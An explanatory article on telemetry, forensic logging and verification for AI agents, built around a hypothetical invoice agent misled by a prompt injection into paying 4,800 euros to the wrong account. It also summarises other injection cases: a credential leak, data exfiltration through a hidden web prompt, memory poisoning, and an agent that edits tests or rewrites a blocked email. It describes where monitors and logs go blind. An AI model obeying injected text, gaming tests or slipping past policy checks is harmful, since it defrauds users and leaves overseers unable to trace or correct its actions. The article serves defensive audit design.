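# Telemetry and forensic analysis for transparent, verifiable AI agents

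## What are telemetry, forensic analysis and verification in an agent system?

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop and acts through software tools. It can read messages, query databases, run commands and pay bills, often with no person watching each step. Telemetry is the data the system emits about its own activity as it works. Forensic analysis reconstructs, after an incident, what the system did and what led to it. Verification uses evidence, rather than the operator's word, to check claims about the system, such as that a particular model produced an output or that nobody has edited a log since it was written. Security teams did all of this with ordinary software long before agents existed, but agents make it harder, mostly because of the way they run.

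### The agent loop

OpenAI's Codex CLI, a coding agent that works on the user's own computer, makes a convenient specimen, because its source code is open and Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, walks through it in detail. The language model itself executes nothing. An ordinary program around it, the harness, does the executing, and one round goes like this:

1. The harness assembles the context, which is everything the model gets as input at this step. In Codex that includes standing instructions, a list of available tools, a note on which folders the agent may write to, the current directory and the user's request.
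2. The harness sends the context to the model, and the model returns text. This is a model call.
3. If the text contains a tool call (a structured request to run a command, query a service or change something), the harness carries it out.
4. The harness appends the request and its result to the context and calls the model again.

The loop stops when the model returns a message for the user instead of a tool call. A single user request can set off hundreds of tool calls before then.

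Each tool call in Codex leaves two entries in the context, one with the tool's name and arguments (Bolin's example is a shell command that prints a README file) and one with the output. Both carry the same identifier. The entry for the model's reasoning holds a readable summary and an encrypted block, which OpenAI's server can decrypt at the next call. The server also puts the final prompt together and controls the system message in it, so the request that the harness sent is not quite the text that the model received. Every model has a maximum input size, so once a conversation passes a set threshold, Codex compacts it by replacing the history with a shorter list of items, one of which is also encrypted. The model then works from the shorter list, and an investigator can read the original history only if someone kept a copy outside the context.

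### An invoice paid to the wrong account

A hypothetical company uses an agent to pay its suppliers' invoices. The agent receives an email that looks like it came from a supplier, with an invoice attached. A paragraph below the invoice lines states that the supplier has changed banks and that the payer must update the details on file before paying. That paragraph is a prompt injection, which is text in the data an agent reads that the agent treats as an instruction. The agent changes the supplier's bank details and pays 4,800 euros to the wrong account. The run consists of eight events.

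| No. | Event | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Task received | The harness receives the job of processing new invoices |
| 2 | Email fetched | The harness downloads the email and adds its text, with the attachment's, to the context |
| 3 | Model call | The model returns a tool call that replaces the supplier's bank details |
| 4 | Supplier record changed | The harness runs that tool call in the accounting system |
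| 5 | Second model call | The model, with the result now in its context, returns a tool call that pays the invoice |
| 6 | Policy check | A conventional program compares the payment with the company's rules and passes it |
| 7 | Payment call | The harness sends the bank an order for 4,800 euros |
| 8 | Bank receipt | The bank confirms the transfer |

Suppose the policy check tests whether the amount is within the agent's limit and whether the account matches the one on file. The account matches because the agent changed the file two events earlier. No password leaked, no program crashed, and each of the eight events, viewed alone, is routine for an accounts department.

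### Why an ordinary log falls short

With a conventional payments program, an investigator who has the input data and the right version of the code can usually reproduce a fault by running the program again, because the code determines the behaviour. In the invoice case, the harness code explains very little because a paragraph of plain English in an attachment steered the run. A conventional log would probably record the attachment's name, size and download time, but it might not include the text that caused the damage.

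Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Predictable Paths*, gathered the views of 23 experts from universities and industry on what a report of an agent security incident should contain. They rank context as the most important part of the runtime record and warn that manipulated context may exist only before or during the run. An incident in a simple AI system may come down to one input and one output, but they argue that reports on agents should describe the whole trajectory of reasoning steps, tool calls, memory accesses and effects on other systems. Event 7 in the invoice case supports this, because on its own it is a valid payment to a supplier on file.

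Rerunning the agent provides only limited evidence of what happened in the original run. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with cyber security agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, gives three reasons why identical prompts can lead to different actions: the model's output is partly random, the contents of the context vary, and the environment changes between runs. If the company gives the same agent the same email the next morning and it flags the new bank details as suspicious, the company can't conclude anything about the day before. If the agent pays again, the company has usefully learned that the attack can work, but it still has no proof that the first payment happened the same way. Pustozerova and colleagues accordingly list reproduction and forensic evidence as separate possible purposes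 of an incident report, and they want forensic readiness (arranging in advance for usable evidence to exist) to be part of building and running the system.

Permissions also complicate the record, because an agent may act with the rights of the person who gave it the task or under its own identity with different rights. Pustozerova and colleagues ask for a record of which identity each tool call used, but even this may not show who caused an action. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a procurement agent with broad access to financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow and uses the agent to alter contracts and approve payments. This pattern is called a confused deputy, in which a trusted party with high privileges acts for someone who has none. The audit log looks legitimate because the authorised agent did approve the payments.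 The bank's entry for the 4,800 euros would likewise be accurate without showing who wanted the money moved.

In another example from the guidance, a user outside the privileged IT group asks a patching agent to install an update on all machines and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its own permissions allow it. An agent with wide write access can destroy the evidence of its own run without intending to hide anything.

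### What happened, why, and who can check

People in this field use "audit", "log" and "transparency" loosely. Much of the confusion goes away if one separates three questions: what happened, why it happened, and whether an outsider can check the answer.

Telemetry is mainly used to establish what happened. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), an early paper on the subject, proposed activity logs, defined as records of certain inputs and outputs of an agent, and gave attribution and forensics after an incident as a use for them. Engineers who monitor distributed software organise such data into traces. A trace is the linked record of one task, and it consists of spans, each of which is a timed step with a pointer to the step that caused it. For the invoice agent, one trace could hold all eight events, with the supplier change (event 4) pointing back to the first model call (event 3). A transcript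 is the stored sequence of inputs, reasoning, tool calls and results, so it is closer to what the model read and wrote. In either record, an entry reading "supplier record changed" would be of little use without the old and new account numbers.

Why it happened is harder, and a complete record of events does not settle it. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, borrow from accident investigation in fields such as aviation and look for a chain of causes at three levels:

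- System factors lie in how developers trained and built the agent. The invoice agent's harness passed the attachment's text to the model without any filter for hidden instructions.
- Contextual factors lie in the task, the tools and the information at hand. Here that means the planted paragraph, and arguably also a tool that let a payment agent edit bank details at all.
- Cognitive errors are failures in how the agent observes, understands, decides or acts. The model handled a sentence in a document as though it were an order from its user.

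These descriptions of the same failure are complementary, and each suggests a different repair (filter the input, remove the tool, train the model differently). Ezell and colleagues acknowledge that the line between system and context can blur. They also give an example where full access still left the cause uncertain. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering. OpenAI had the training data, the model and all its own change records, but could only hypothesize that several changes that looked beneficial individually had caused the problem in combination.

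The order of events also doesn't establish what caused what. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works on agent records, distinguishes what happened, what influenced an outcome, and what evidence supports that outcome. A tool's output can influence a decision without justifying it, and a false item in an agent's memory can cause an action without being evidence for anything. In the invoice example, the trace shows the attachment entering the context at event 2 and the bank details changing at event 4, which makes the attachment a strong suspect. Showing that it was the cause would take more evidence, such as repeated runs with and without the paragraph, and even those would give only a probability for runs of this kind, not certainty about this one. Even if the paragraph did cause the change, it didn't justify it, because an unverified attachment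 is not evidence of a supplier's bank account.

The last question is whether someone outside the company, say the supplier who is still waiting for the money, or an insurer, can check any of this. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, offer useful vocabulary. Accountability, in their terms, is the ability to determine whether a system complied with policy and to assign responsibility. Auditability is the property of the system that makes this possible, namely that it produces and preserves enough trustworthy evidence. Auditing is the process of working through that evidence. They write the result of a defensible audit as

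$$V = (s, c, \nu, r, \sigma)$$

where $s$ is the action under review, $c$ the circumstances in which it took place, $\nu$ the finding on whether it complied with a stated policy, $r$ the responsible component or chain of components, and $\sigma$ the guarantee that protects the record from alteration. For the invoice, $s$ might be the change of bank details, $c$ the run with its email and model calls, and $r$ a chain from the sender of the email through the model to the accounting tool.

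The finding $\nu$ is either "comply" or "violate". An auditor who tests a policy against the log may also get a third outcome, "undecidable", in which case there is no finding to enter. In practice, this outcome may be the important one. Suppose the company has a rule that a person must approve every change of bank details. If the log has no field for approvals, an auditor cannot tell whether the agent broke the rule, and more entries in the same format would not help. Nian and colleagues prove this as a short proposition and say that it is not a deep result, but it means that somebody has to decide before the system runs which rules an auditor will want to test.

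The digital signature $\sigma$ lets a third party confirm that a record is unchanged without relying on the system that produced it. It does not show that the record is accurate. If the harness logged the wrong account number and then signed the entry, the signature would still be valid. Few systems have even this protection. Only two of the approaches that Nian and colleagues reviewed had any form of tamper-evident or cryptographically protected record, and Wang and colleagues also found little reporting of such protection. Neither group claims that its review is exhaustive.

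A system is transparent if people can see what it does and what it consists of. It can be transparent without being verifiable, or verifiable without being transparent. For example, a company that publishes a readable log is transparent, but outsiders cannot verify the log if the company could have edited it before publication. The company could instead keep the log private and send its insurer a digest of it on the day of the payment. A digest is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and it changes if the file changes. The insurer could not read the log from the digest, but if it received the log a year later, it could confirm that the log had not changed since that day.

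### The Coalition for Secure AI's third principle

The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group started in July 2024, brings several of these requirements together. It operates under OASIS Open, an international standards consortium. Campus Technology's *Tech Giants Form Open Source AI Security Group* (2024) lists Microsoft, Nvidia, Google, IBM, Intel and PayPal among the founding sponsors, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon among the other founding members. In CoSAI's *Coalition for Secure AI Unveils New Agentic Identity and Security Research* (2026), a committee chair from IBM points out that some of these firms compete directly and puts the membership at more than forty organisations.

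In July 2025, CoSAI's technical steering committee released its "Principles for Secure-by-Design Agentic Systems". The first principle is that people should govern agents and someone should be accountable for them. The second is that agents should have narrow entitlements and their failures should be predictable. The third is that agents should be "Transparent and Verifiable", and it has three parts (CoSAI, 2025).

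The first part of CoSAI's advice is supply chain controls, which cover "provenance and selection, model integrity, and runtime validation". Provenance is the documented origin and history of a component. CoSAI advises organisations to establish it for models, tools, training and evaluation data and core system prompts, and then to keep confirming that the system in production is the one they approved. The second part is "comprehensive telemetry of inputs, plans, decisions, communications, and outputs", recorded in detailed logs that nobody can alter. The third is monitoring, comprehension and forensic analysis, so that staff can follow the agent in real time and investigate afterwards. CoSAI reasons that control over an agent requires both containment and integrity, and that messages between agents open routes of attack that traditional monitoring may miss.

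In the invoice case, supply chain controls would have shown which model, prompt and tools were running that day. They would not have stopped the payment, because every component was the approved one and the attack came in as data. Monitoring might have caught a change of bank details followed immediately by a payment to the new account. If telemetry included the attachment's text, it would have preserved the injected paragraph for forensic analysis the next morning.

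The principle states the aims of companies, many of which sell agents or security products for them, and CoSAI's explanation sets no pass-or-fail thresholds. The word "comprehensive" is the most likely to cause problems. The Australian Signals Directorate, which also wants thorough logging, observes that long reasoning chains and large contexts produce enormous, repetitive logs that make meaningful signals hard to find. Pustozerova and colleagues also point to the cost of storage and the legal duty to minimize personal data, and they treat the right balance as an open research problem.

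CoSAI's explanation of "verifiable" also leaves open who does the verifying. The runtime validation it recommends is a check that an operator can run on its own system, and the stated purposes of the monitoring and forensic part are oversight and incident response. An operator could do all of this well and still have only its own account of events to show the unpaid supplier.

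## What must an agent system record?

CoSAI asks for comprehensive telemetry but doesn't list the fields, so whoever builds the agent has to choose them. A workable test is to remove a field and see which question an investigator can no longer answer. With only a list of tool calls, an investigator may struggle to tell that an agent was hijacked, because a hijacked agent still acts with valid permissions. In *Clawed and Dangerous*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a scenario in which a coding agent reads hidden instructions in a bug report, leaks the developer's cloud credentials and deletes the project's version history. The log contains only tool calls that look legitimate.

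### The payment as a record

In the invoice case, the money left at event 7. A usable record of that event might look like this, with invented values.

| Field | Value at event 7 | Question that fails without it |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Event 7 of the run, after event 6; the model asked for it at event 5 | Is an entry missing, and what led to this one? |
| Time | 09:14:07.318 UTC, harness clock | Which entry in the bank's own log matches? |
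| Agent | invoice-agent, version 2.3 | Which program acted? |
| Acting for | Accounts clerk, under a standing instruction | Whose authority did it use? |
| Model | Name requested, exact version served, temperature 0.2 | Had the model changed since the last good run? |
| Digests | One for the system prompt, one for the tool definitions | Did the agent have the approved instructions and tools? |
| Context | List of 14 text segments, including the attachment, with the label "external, unverified" | What had the model read? |
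| Model output | The tool call as the model returned it at event 5 | Did the model ask for this, or did the harness change it? |
| Tool arguments | Transfer of 4,800 euros, payee, new account number, invoice number | What did the harness order? |
| Result | Pending; the receipt follows as event 8 with the same identifier | Did the order take effect? |
| Policy decision | Amount within limit; account matches the file, which event 4 changed; passed | Which rule let it through, and on what data? |
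| Approval | None required, none given | Did a person agree? |
| Memory | None read, none written | Did an earlier run shape this one? |
| Messages from other agents | None | Did another agent ask for it? |

The entries that read "none" take only a few bytes and are worth recording. Nian and colleagues point out that a measure of how much of a run the log covers can't by itself distinguish a phase that never happened from one that nobody recorded. They suggest explicit markers at the start and end of each phase but leave the problem open. Similarly, an explicit "none" in the approval field distinguishes an action that had no approval from one whose approval wasn't recorded.

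### Identity, model and instructions

Logs need separate fields for the agent and the person it acts for because one agent may pass work to another. In an example from Nian and colleagues, agent A delegates a task to agent B, which uses a third-party skill (an add-on with instructions and code) to call an outside service. The log records B's call, but not that A started the task or that B chose the skill during the run, so an investigator can't trace the call back past B.

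The model name in a request is often not enough to identify the model that ran, because a provider can serve a more specific version under a general name. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, a draft standard for telemetry, has separate fields for the model requested and the model that answered. It also warns that the recording software may not know the actual provider, because many hosts offer the same programming interface. Recording settings such as temperature, which controls how random the output is, helps anyone who wants to rerun the step. Recording the seed, a number that starts the random process, also helps, although the standard says only that using the same seed makes the same result more likely.

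System prompts and tool definitions are long and seldom change, so the system can store one copy and record a digest at each step. A matching digest shows that the agent had the approved text in its context, but not whether the text had any effect. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites a study of the rule files that agents load at the start of a task, in which 84 to 96% of the security rules had no matching control in the harness. If the invoice agent's prompt had included "never change bank details", the digest would have matched and the tool would still have let the agent change them. Shah and Kathrotia therefore want the record to map each written rule to the control that enforces it, if there is one.

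### What the model read and returned

The context field must record what the model received at that step, which can differ from the conversation, usually because of compaction. On one test suite that Shah and Kathrotia describe, programs that compact an agent's history kept on average only 17% of the constraints the user had stated. Suppose the clerk had written "don't pay into accounts that changed this week" and compaction dropped the sentence. In the full transcript, the agent would appear to have disobeyed an instruction that was no longer in its context. Shah and Kathrotia propose recording at each compaction which constraints survived, with a pointer to the original text.

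The harness itself also has to label each segment of the context with its source. In a study that replayed old agent logs through a monitor, a single planted line of false provenance made a simple check miss most of the runs it would otherwise have flagged. The attack stopped working once the monitor matched each piece of returned text to a tool call the harness had issued.

Even an exact copy of the text may omit state that affects an agent's decisions. Model servers keep a KV cache of intermediate results so that they don't have to process the same text again. Shah and Kathrotia cite tests in which the harness abandoned a line of work and removed it from the request, but the server kept the cached state. The leftover state changed a protected decision in 25 of the 63 audited cases. Shah and Kathrotia expect the problem mainly where a server holds state over a long session. They ask that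 the record include the cache's identifier, or a flag if the provider hides the identifier.

An agent system should record the model's output in its own field, separate from the tool call the harness carried out. A harness may reject a malformed request or block a forbidden one, and a log of completed calls would omit both. Many systems also store the model's reasoning text in the same field, though its value as evidence of motive is a separate problem.

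### Actions and permissions

An agent system should record tool arguments and results for the same reason it should record the account numbers in the supplier change. Nian and colleagues describe a log that records a database call but omits the query and the data returned.

Policy decisions are most important to record when they go against the agent. In another of their examples, an agent sends an email after reading customer records. The log leaves out that a policy check blocked an earlier version, that the agent rewrote the message and that a person approved the second attempt. Without this record, nobody can tell an ordinary email from a successful attempt to get round the rule. The log also needs to include the data that the check relied on. At event 6 in the invoice run, "passed" would be true but unhelpful, while "account matches the file, which event 4 changed" would almost reveal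 the fraud.

For each approval, an agent system must record the number of uses as well as a name. An agent may use one approval several times when it retries a step, delegates it or resumes after a crash. A clerk who approved one payment of 4,800 euros might find that the agent made two, each with a valid approval attached. Shah and Kathrotia's reported fix is to count the uses in a store outside the model's context, where a rollback or retry cannot reset the count.

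Existing logs are weak on these points. In the replay study, the logs rarely included approvals and never included timestamps. The monitor therefore could not test rules such as "approval must precede payment" and had to flag risky types of action instead. It caught most of the attack chains but also flagged 29.3% of the harmless runs.

### Memory, other agents, order and time

Some agents keep notes from one task to the next, so the cause of an action may lie in a run that ended weeks earlier. Shah and Kathrotia cite a web agent that read one manipulated product page, saved its instructions to memory and later recalled them on other websites. The record of a memory write should identify the source text, the writer and the degree of trust, and the record of a read should list the entries returned, so that investigators can trace an action beyond the agent's memory to its origin.

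Memory systems tend to lose information about how far a source can be trusted. When a system merges its entries, it can keep a claim but drop the restrictions that came with the source, so that "an unverified email gives this account number" becomes "this is the account number". This happened in 48 of the 49 combinations of memory system and model in one set of tests. Storing an authority label with each entry eliminated the resulting unauthorised actions.

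Requests that pass between agents can be hard to trace. *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (Siddharth, Garai and colleagues, 2026) describes an IBM system in which five agents each write their own log, so an engineer following one request has to join the logs of all the agents it reached. Passing the trace identifier with each message would link those logs directly. The message record should also include the task, the data and permissions sent with it, and the answer returned.

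If the harness numbers its events, an investigator can tell that one is missing when the log goes from 6 to 8. Recording the time of each event also lets the investigator match it to records elsewhere, such as the bank's log. But clocks on different machines disagree, so explicit references from one message to the next show the order of fast exchanges between two systems more reliably.

### Traces, spans and OpenTelemetry

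Companies can record most of these fields in the tracing systems they already run. OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that defines common formats for telemetry. In its trace format, all spans in a trace share one identifier, and each span has a pointer to its parent span and a list of named attributes. The project's semantic conventions standardize the attribute names so that one vendor's viewer can interpret another vendor's spans.

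The version of the generative AI conventions current in April 2026 lists eight operations. The most relevant to agents are `create_agent`, `invoke_agent`, `execute_tool`, `retrieval` (a search for documents) and `chat` (a model call). In the invoice run, one `invoke_agent` span would cover the whole run, with `chat` spans inside it for events 3 and 5 and `execute_tool` spans for events 4 and 7. The list doesn't include a policy check or a human approval, so the company would have to invent its own span for event 6. Later versions add operations for plans, workflows and memory.

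The contents of such a trace depend on each attribute's requirement level. For an agent invocation, only the operation name and the provider are always required. The model that answered, the token counts and the temperature are "recommended". The chat history, the model's replies, the system instructions and the tool definitions are "opt-in", so the software leaves them out unless someone turns them on. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* also makes the text of a search query and the list of retrieved documents opt-in. When that list is recorded, each document's entry needs only an identifier and a relevance score.

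These defaults make sense for a company that wants to chart speed and cost. The conventions warn that prompts often contain personal data, and tool definitions can be large. But on default settings, the invoice company would have a timeline of model calls with token counts and no record of the injected paragraph. To have that record, someone must turn on content capture before the incident. That person should also check how much of the content is recorded, since the conventions allow software to filter or truncate messages.

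OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI are not stable. Their status is "Development", and Greptime (2026), a database vendor, lists changes to them in every release from v1.37 to v1.41. In v1.37 the project replaced the attribute `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name` and reorganised the chat history. In v1.41 it split `invoke_agent` into one span for remote agents and another for agents in the same process. The project moved the conventions to their own repository in June 2026. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026), an article from the AI gateway vendor TrueFoundry, reports that this repository had no official release as of 21 August.

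OpenTelemetry tells software built on v1.36 or earlier of its conventions to keep emitting the old names by default and to switch only if the operator sets an option. A company with two tracing libraries can easily have both old and new names in one archive, so an investigator who searches for only one will miss some of the runs without warning. It helps to store the version of the conventions with every record.

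### What W3C PROV adds

A span's parent pointer shows which operation started a step. The supplier change might sit under the model call that requested it, or both might sit under the agent invocation, depending on how the developer set up the tracing. Neither arrangement shows which data the step relied on. A reader can work this out by eye in a run of eight events, but it is much harder in a run of several hundred.

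PROV, a data model that the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) published in 2013, deals with this directly. It has entities (pieces of data), activities (processes that use or produce data) and agents, meaning anyone or anything that bears responsibility, people and organisations included. Typed relations connect them. For the invoice run they would include:

- The supplier change generated version 2 of the supplier record.
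- Version 2 derives from the text of the attachment.
- The policy check and the payment call used version 2.
- The invoice agent acted on behalf of the accounts clerk.

An investigator can follow these links from the payment back to the attachment without reviewing the agent's other actions in between. Treating the supplier record as two versions also makes clear that "the account on file" at event 6 means the new one.

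One of the links is hard to record because it runs through a language model. The harness can record what was in the context, but not which parts the model used. A text search can trace the account number, because the same digits appear in the attachment and in the tool call. The decision to pay has no matching text to search for, so any segment in the context may have contributed to it. Wang and colleagues, whose survey builds on PROV, propose explicitly marking such links as candidates, meaning only that a contribution is possible. Trust labels have a related problem. If compaction merges twenty segments into one summary and the summary takes the lowest trust level among them, a single outside email makes the whole summary untrusted.

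Shah and Kathrotia tried to measure how much the extra links help locate faults. They built a record format with lineage, authorisation state and a list of what each rewrite dropped, and tested it on 240 multi-step runs. Half of the runs contained a planted fault of one of six kinds, such as an injected instruction or a reused approval. The full format identified the exact step where the fault began in 98.3% of the faulty runs, compared with 16.7% for a log of tool calls and 10.8% for spans in the style of OpenTelemetry's conventions. The full format's rate fell to 48.3% without lineage, 65.0% without the authorisation and cache fields, and 83.3% without the record of rewrites.

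The near-perfect score is somewhat suspect because the same two people designed the format, the faults and the comparison, and the six kinds of fault correspond closely to the fields they had added. The drops in score are more informative than the total, since each one shows that a certain kind of fault leaves no trace anywhere else. Lineage, which ordinary tracing lacks, was by far the most valuable addition.

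### Five dimensions and 617 findings

A company cannot tell from a long list of fields whether its record is good enough. Nian and colleagues start from the verdict an auditor has to deliver, $V = (s, c, \nu, r, \sigma)$, and match each of its five parts to one dimension of auditability.

| Dimension | Part of the verdict | Main measures | A failure in the invoice run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | $s$, the action | Share of relevant actions in the record; share of required fields that survive for each | The log has the supplier change without the account numbers |
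| Lifecycle coverage | $c$, the circumstances | Share of phases in the record, such as retries, approvals and handoffs | A blocked first attempt at the payment left no entry |
| Policy checkability | $\nu$, the finding | Share of rules that an auditor can decide from the record | There is no field for approvals |
| Responsibility attribution | $r$, the responsible chain | Share of actions with a complete chain | The chain stops at the agent |
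| Evidence integrity | $\sigma$, the guarantee | Level of protection, from none to signed records | An administrator can edit the log unnoticed |

The paper treats the five dimensions as separate because any one can fail while the others hold. It also considers other candidates, placing speed of detection under policy checkability and treating privacy as a limit on how to collect evidence, not a part of auditability. It acknowledges that it has no formal proof that five is the right number. A system counts as auditable if it meets a threshold on each dimension, but the paper gives no guidance on where to set the thresholds. The scheme covers only rules that a program can check, such as "this tool needs prior approval", which excludes a rule against disclosing anything that could identify a customer.

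To show that public agent software falls short, researchers scanned six open-source projects (OpenHands, Generative Agents, SWE-agent, Gorilla, MLAgentBench and CodeAct) with Agent Audit, their own tool that looks for security weaknesses in source code without running it. The scan produced 617 findings, and the tool rated 269 of them critical. About 64% concern tool functions that accept whatever the model sends without checking it.

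That number counts places in the code that match a pattern the scanner treats as insecure, not missing log fields, confirmed vulnerabilities or incidents. Nian and colleagues call it lower-bound evidence because they reason that projects which neglect basic security are unlikely to meet the stricter demands of an audit. This is plausible when agents don't authenticate each other, since a record of who asked for what is then of little use. The inference is weaker for unchecked tool inputs, because a harness can accurately log a call that it never validated. "Lower bound" also overstates what a static scan can show, since a scan can raise false alarms as well as miss problems, and 483 of the 617 findings fell outside the tool's highest tier of confidence.

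The six projects are also all open source, and several are research prototypes, so the count offers little guidance on commercial agents. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that they rely on their own tools and have not yet fully audited a running system. A direct measurement would require keeping an independent list of everything a running agent did and counting how many of those actions and fields appear in its log. In the meantime, Nian and colleagues propose that developers publish an "Auditability Card" that answers six questions, one for each dimension and one on what happens when logs are missing.

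### What it costs to store

The context dominates the cost, because the harness sends the whole of it again at every step. Take a run of 200 steps with an average context of 100,000 tokens (a token is a fragment of text, about four bytes in English). Saving every request in full gives

$$200 \times 100{,}000 = 20{,}000{,}000 \text{ tokens} \approx 80 \text{ MB}$$

A company with a thousand such runs a day would add 80 GB a day, or about 29 TB a year.

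Nearly all of this is repetition. Suppose the context starts at 50,000 tokens and each step adds 500, half of it model output and half tool results. The average is then still about 100,000 tokens, but the distinct text comes to only

$$50{,}000 + 200 \times 500 = 150{,}000 \text{ tokens} \approx 0.6 \text{ MB}$$

The harness can store each segment once, under its digest, and record each step's context as a list of digests. This cuts the stored text by a factor of about 130, and anyone can still rebuild the exact context by looking up the digests.

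If the run starts with 20 segments and gains two per step, the average list over 200 steps has about 220 entries. At 32 bytes per digest, 200 complete lists take 1.4 MB, more than twice as much as the text. Recording each context as "the previous one plus these two segments" reduces that to about 19 KB. After a compaction, the context no longer extends the previous one, so the harness has to write out a new list.

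The structured records take little space and little time to write. In Shah and Kathrotia's tests they averaged 524 bytes, or about half a megabyte per thousand, and the harness took a median of 12 to 22 microseconds to write one for most record types. Agents that work from screenshots need far more storage. A thousand images can take up from hundreds of megabytes to several gigabytes, and the harness can't capture a screen again once it has changed.

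Sharing segments makes deletion harder. If a company erases an old email from the store, every run that used it loses that part of its recorded context. Only the email's digest remains, which is enough to check a copy from elsewhere. Shah and Kathrotia add that if part of a session has flowed into an agent's memory, the company must keep that part for as long as the memory exists, regardless of the usual retention period.

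### Why random sampling loses the evidence

Another way to save space is to keep only some of the traces. Unneeded traces raise storage costs, so Siddharth and colleagues built an agent that recommends which ones to discard and asks the user before applying a policy. Keeping only some traces works well for performance monitoring. If a company has a million runs a month, of which 2% fail, and keeps a random 1% of the traces, the failure rate in those 10,000 traces will usually be within 0.3 percentage points of the true rate.

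An investigation needs the trace of one particular run, and under the same policy the fraudulent payment's trace has a 1% chance of surviving. If the attacker's email reached three runs, the chance that all three traces are gone is $0.99^3$, or 97%. Sampling individual events is worse, because investigators need the links between events to explain what happened. If the system kept each event with a probability of one half, all eight events of the invoice run would have a 1 in 256 chance of surviving.

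Sampling more selectively can still miss the runs that matter. OpenTelemetry lists the attributes that may matter for a sampling decision and should be available when a span starts: the operation, the provider, the model, and the server's address and port. These would be the same for a genuine payment and a fraudulent one. Some systems wait until a run has finished and keep it if it was slow or ended in an error, but the invoice run finished without delay or error. Its importance became clear only when the supplier asked for the money, perhaps weeks later.

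A company can still sample data used only to analyze performance, such as detailed timings. It should keep every action that changes something outside the agent, along with the context, policy decisions and memory entries behind it. If each segment is stored once, the text for all thousand daily runs in the example takes up about 0.6 GB, so randomly discarding some of it would save little space.

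## At which layers should the recording be done?

A harness can fill in nearly every field of the payment record in the previous section. But its log covers only what passes through the harness, and an agent with enough access to the machine could edit the log. The payment also leaves traces in the operating system, on the network and at the bank, so the company could record it at several points.

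| Recording point | What it records | What it misses | Who could alter the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code inside the agent application | Steps the developer chose to log, in business terms such as "invoice read" | Steps nobody thought to log; anything a separate program does | The developer, the operator, or an agent that can edit the application |
| Harness | The context, the model's output, each tool call and its result | What a command does once it has started | The operator, or an agent with write access to the harness's files |
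| Gateway that tool calls pass through | Each request, the account it used and the response | The context behind the request; requests that take another route | The team that runs the gateway |
| Operating system | Processes, file access and connections on that machine | The purpose of each; anything on another machine | Anyone with administrator rights, including an agent that has them |
| Network | Addresses, times and amounts of data | The content, which is normally encrypted; actions that stay on the machine | The network's administrators |
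| Outside service, such as the bank | The order it received and what it did with it | The context behind the order; everything that never reached the service | The service |

Recordings made at two different layers can overlap very little. *Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes a prepared agent task in which a script wrote and renamed a temporary file, and an unrelated program on the same machine later read it. Langfuse, a tracing platform for agent applications, recorded the prompts and model calls but none of the file operations. The paper's own recorder, which works inside the operating system, logged the file operations but no prompts. Langfuse could have followed the file into the second program if somebody had added tracing to that program and passed it the trace identifier, but this requires knowing in advance which programs will matter.

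### The gap in meaning

Suppose a coding agent asks the harness to run the tests. The harness logs the command and its output, perhaps "212 passed". The operating system's record of the same minute shows a shell starting Python, several hundred file opens, a new cache folder and a connection to an outside address.

If an agent edits a test file so that it uploads the developer's passwords, and then runs the tests, the harness log still reads "run the tests" and "212 passed". The operating system's record shows the upload, but tests often connect to other machines for legitimate reasons, and that record doesn't include the request needed to tell whether this connection was legitimate. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) calls this the semantic gap.

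Neither record can simply replace the other. *ExecWeave* (Wong and Chen, 2026) points out that a command in the agent's log doesn't prove that the process ran, and that seeing a process open a connection doesn't show which agent was responsible. An agent and its sub-agent may even share a process, in which case the process number can't distinguish them.

### Observing an agent from the operating system

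Zheng and colleagues built AgentSight, which records an agent's activity without requiring changes to the agent. It uses eBPF, a Linux feature that lets an administrator run small, pre-checked programs inside the kernel (the core of the operating system) whenever a chosen event occurs. Some of its probes copy the prompts and the model's responses as plain text at the functions that encrypt and decrypt network traffic. Others record new processes, opened files and connections. A filter discards events from programs that the agent did not start, directly or indirectly.

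AgentSight then links each response from the model to the system events that followed, using three signals:

- Process ancestry: the event came from the agent's process or one of its descendants.
- Time: the event happened within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds after the response.
- Matching text: a filename, web address or command in the response also appears in the system event.

A second language model checks the joined record for suspicious behavior. In one test, a coding agent had to build a project whose README file led to a web page with a hidden prompt. The agent followed the prompt and sent the machine's list of user accounts to an outside server. AgentSight captured 521 events and merged them into 37, and the second model identified the attack. This is a case study, and Zheng and colleagues don't report how often the links are correct.

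The benefit depends on what the agent does. A coding agent starts programs that nobody chose in advance, so most of its effects may be missing from the harness log. The invoice agent changes a supplier record and orders a payment on other companies' machines, so a recorder on its own machine can at best capture what it sent and received. The record is also protected from the agent only while the agent has no administrator rights. Zheng and colleagues describe the kernel boundary as tamper-proof, but Cui and colleagues are more careful and explicitly assume that the attacker does not control the kernel.

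### Joining the records, and where it fails

A shared identifier is the most reliable way to join records from different layers. The harness attaches the trace identifier to a tool call, and the gateway and the accounting system store it with their own entries, so an investigator can look it up. If a component doesn't pass the identifier on, the records can't be linked past that point. *Agent libOS* (2026) takes this approach further and describes a system that runs the tools itself. The system explicitly links the model call to the tool and the tool to the resource, and it lists any missing evidence, but it doesn't cover the rest of the machine.

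Without a shared identifier, an investigator has to rely on ancestry and timing, and both fail for background processes. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that an attacker has manipulated into writing a malicious script and an entry for cron, the Linux program that runs scheduled jobs. The agent exits, and an hour later cron starts the script, which connects to the attacker's machine. Cron is not a descendant of the agent, and an hour is far longer than half a second. Bao and colleagues conclude from AgentSight's design that it would miss the connection, but they did not run it on the attack.

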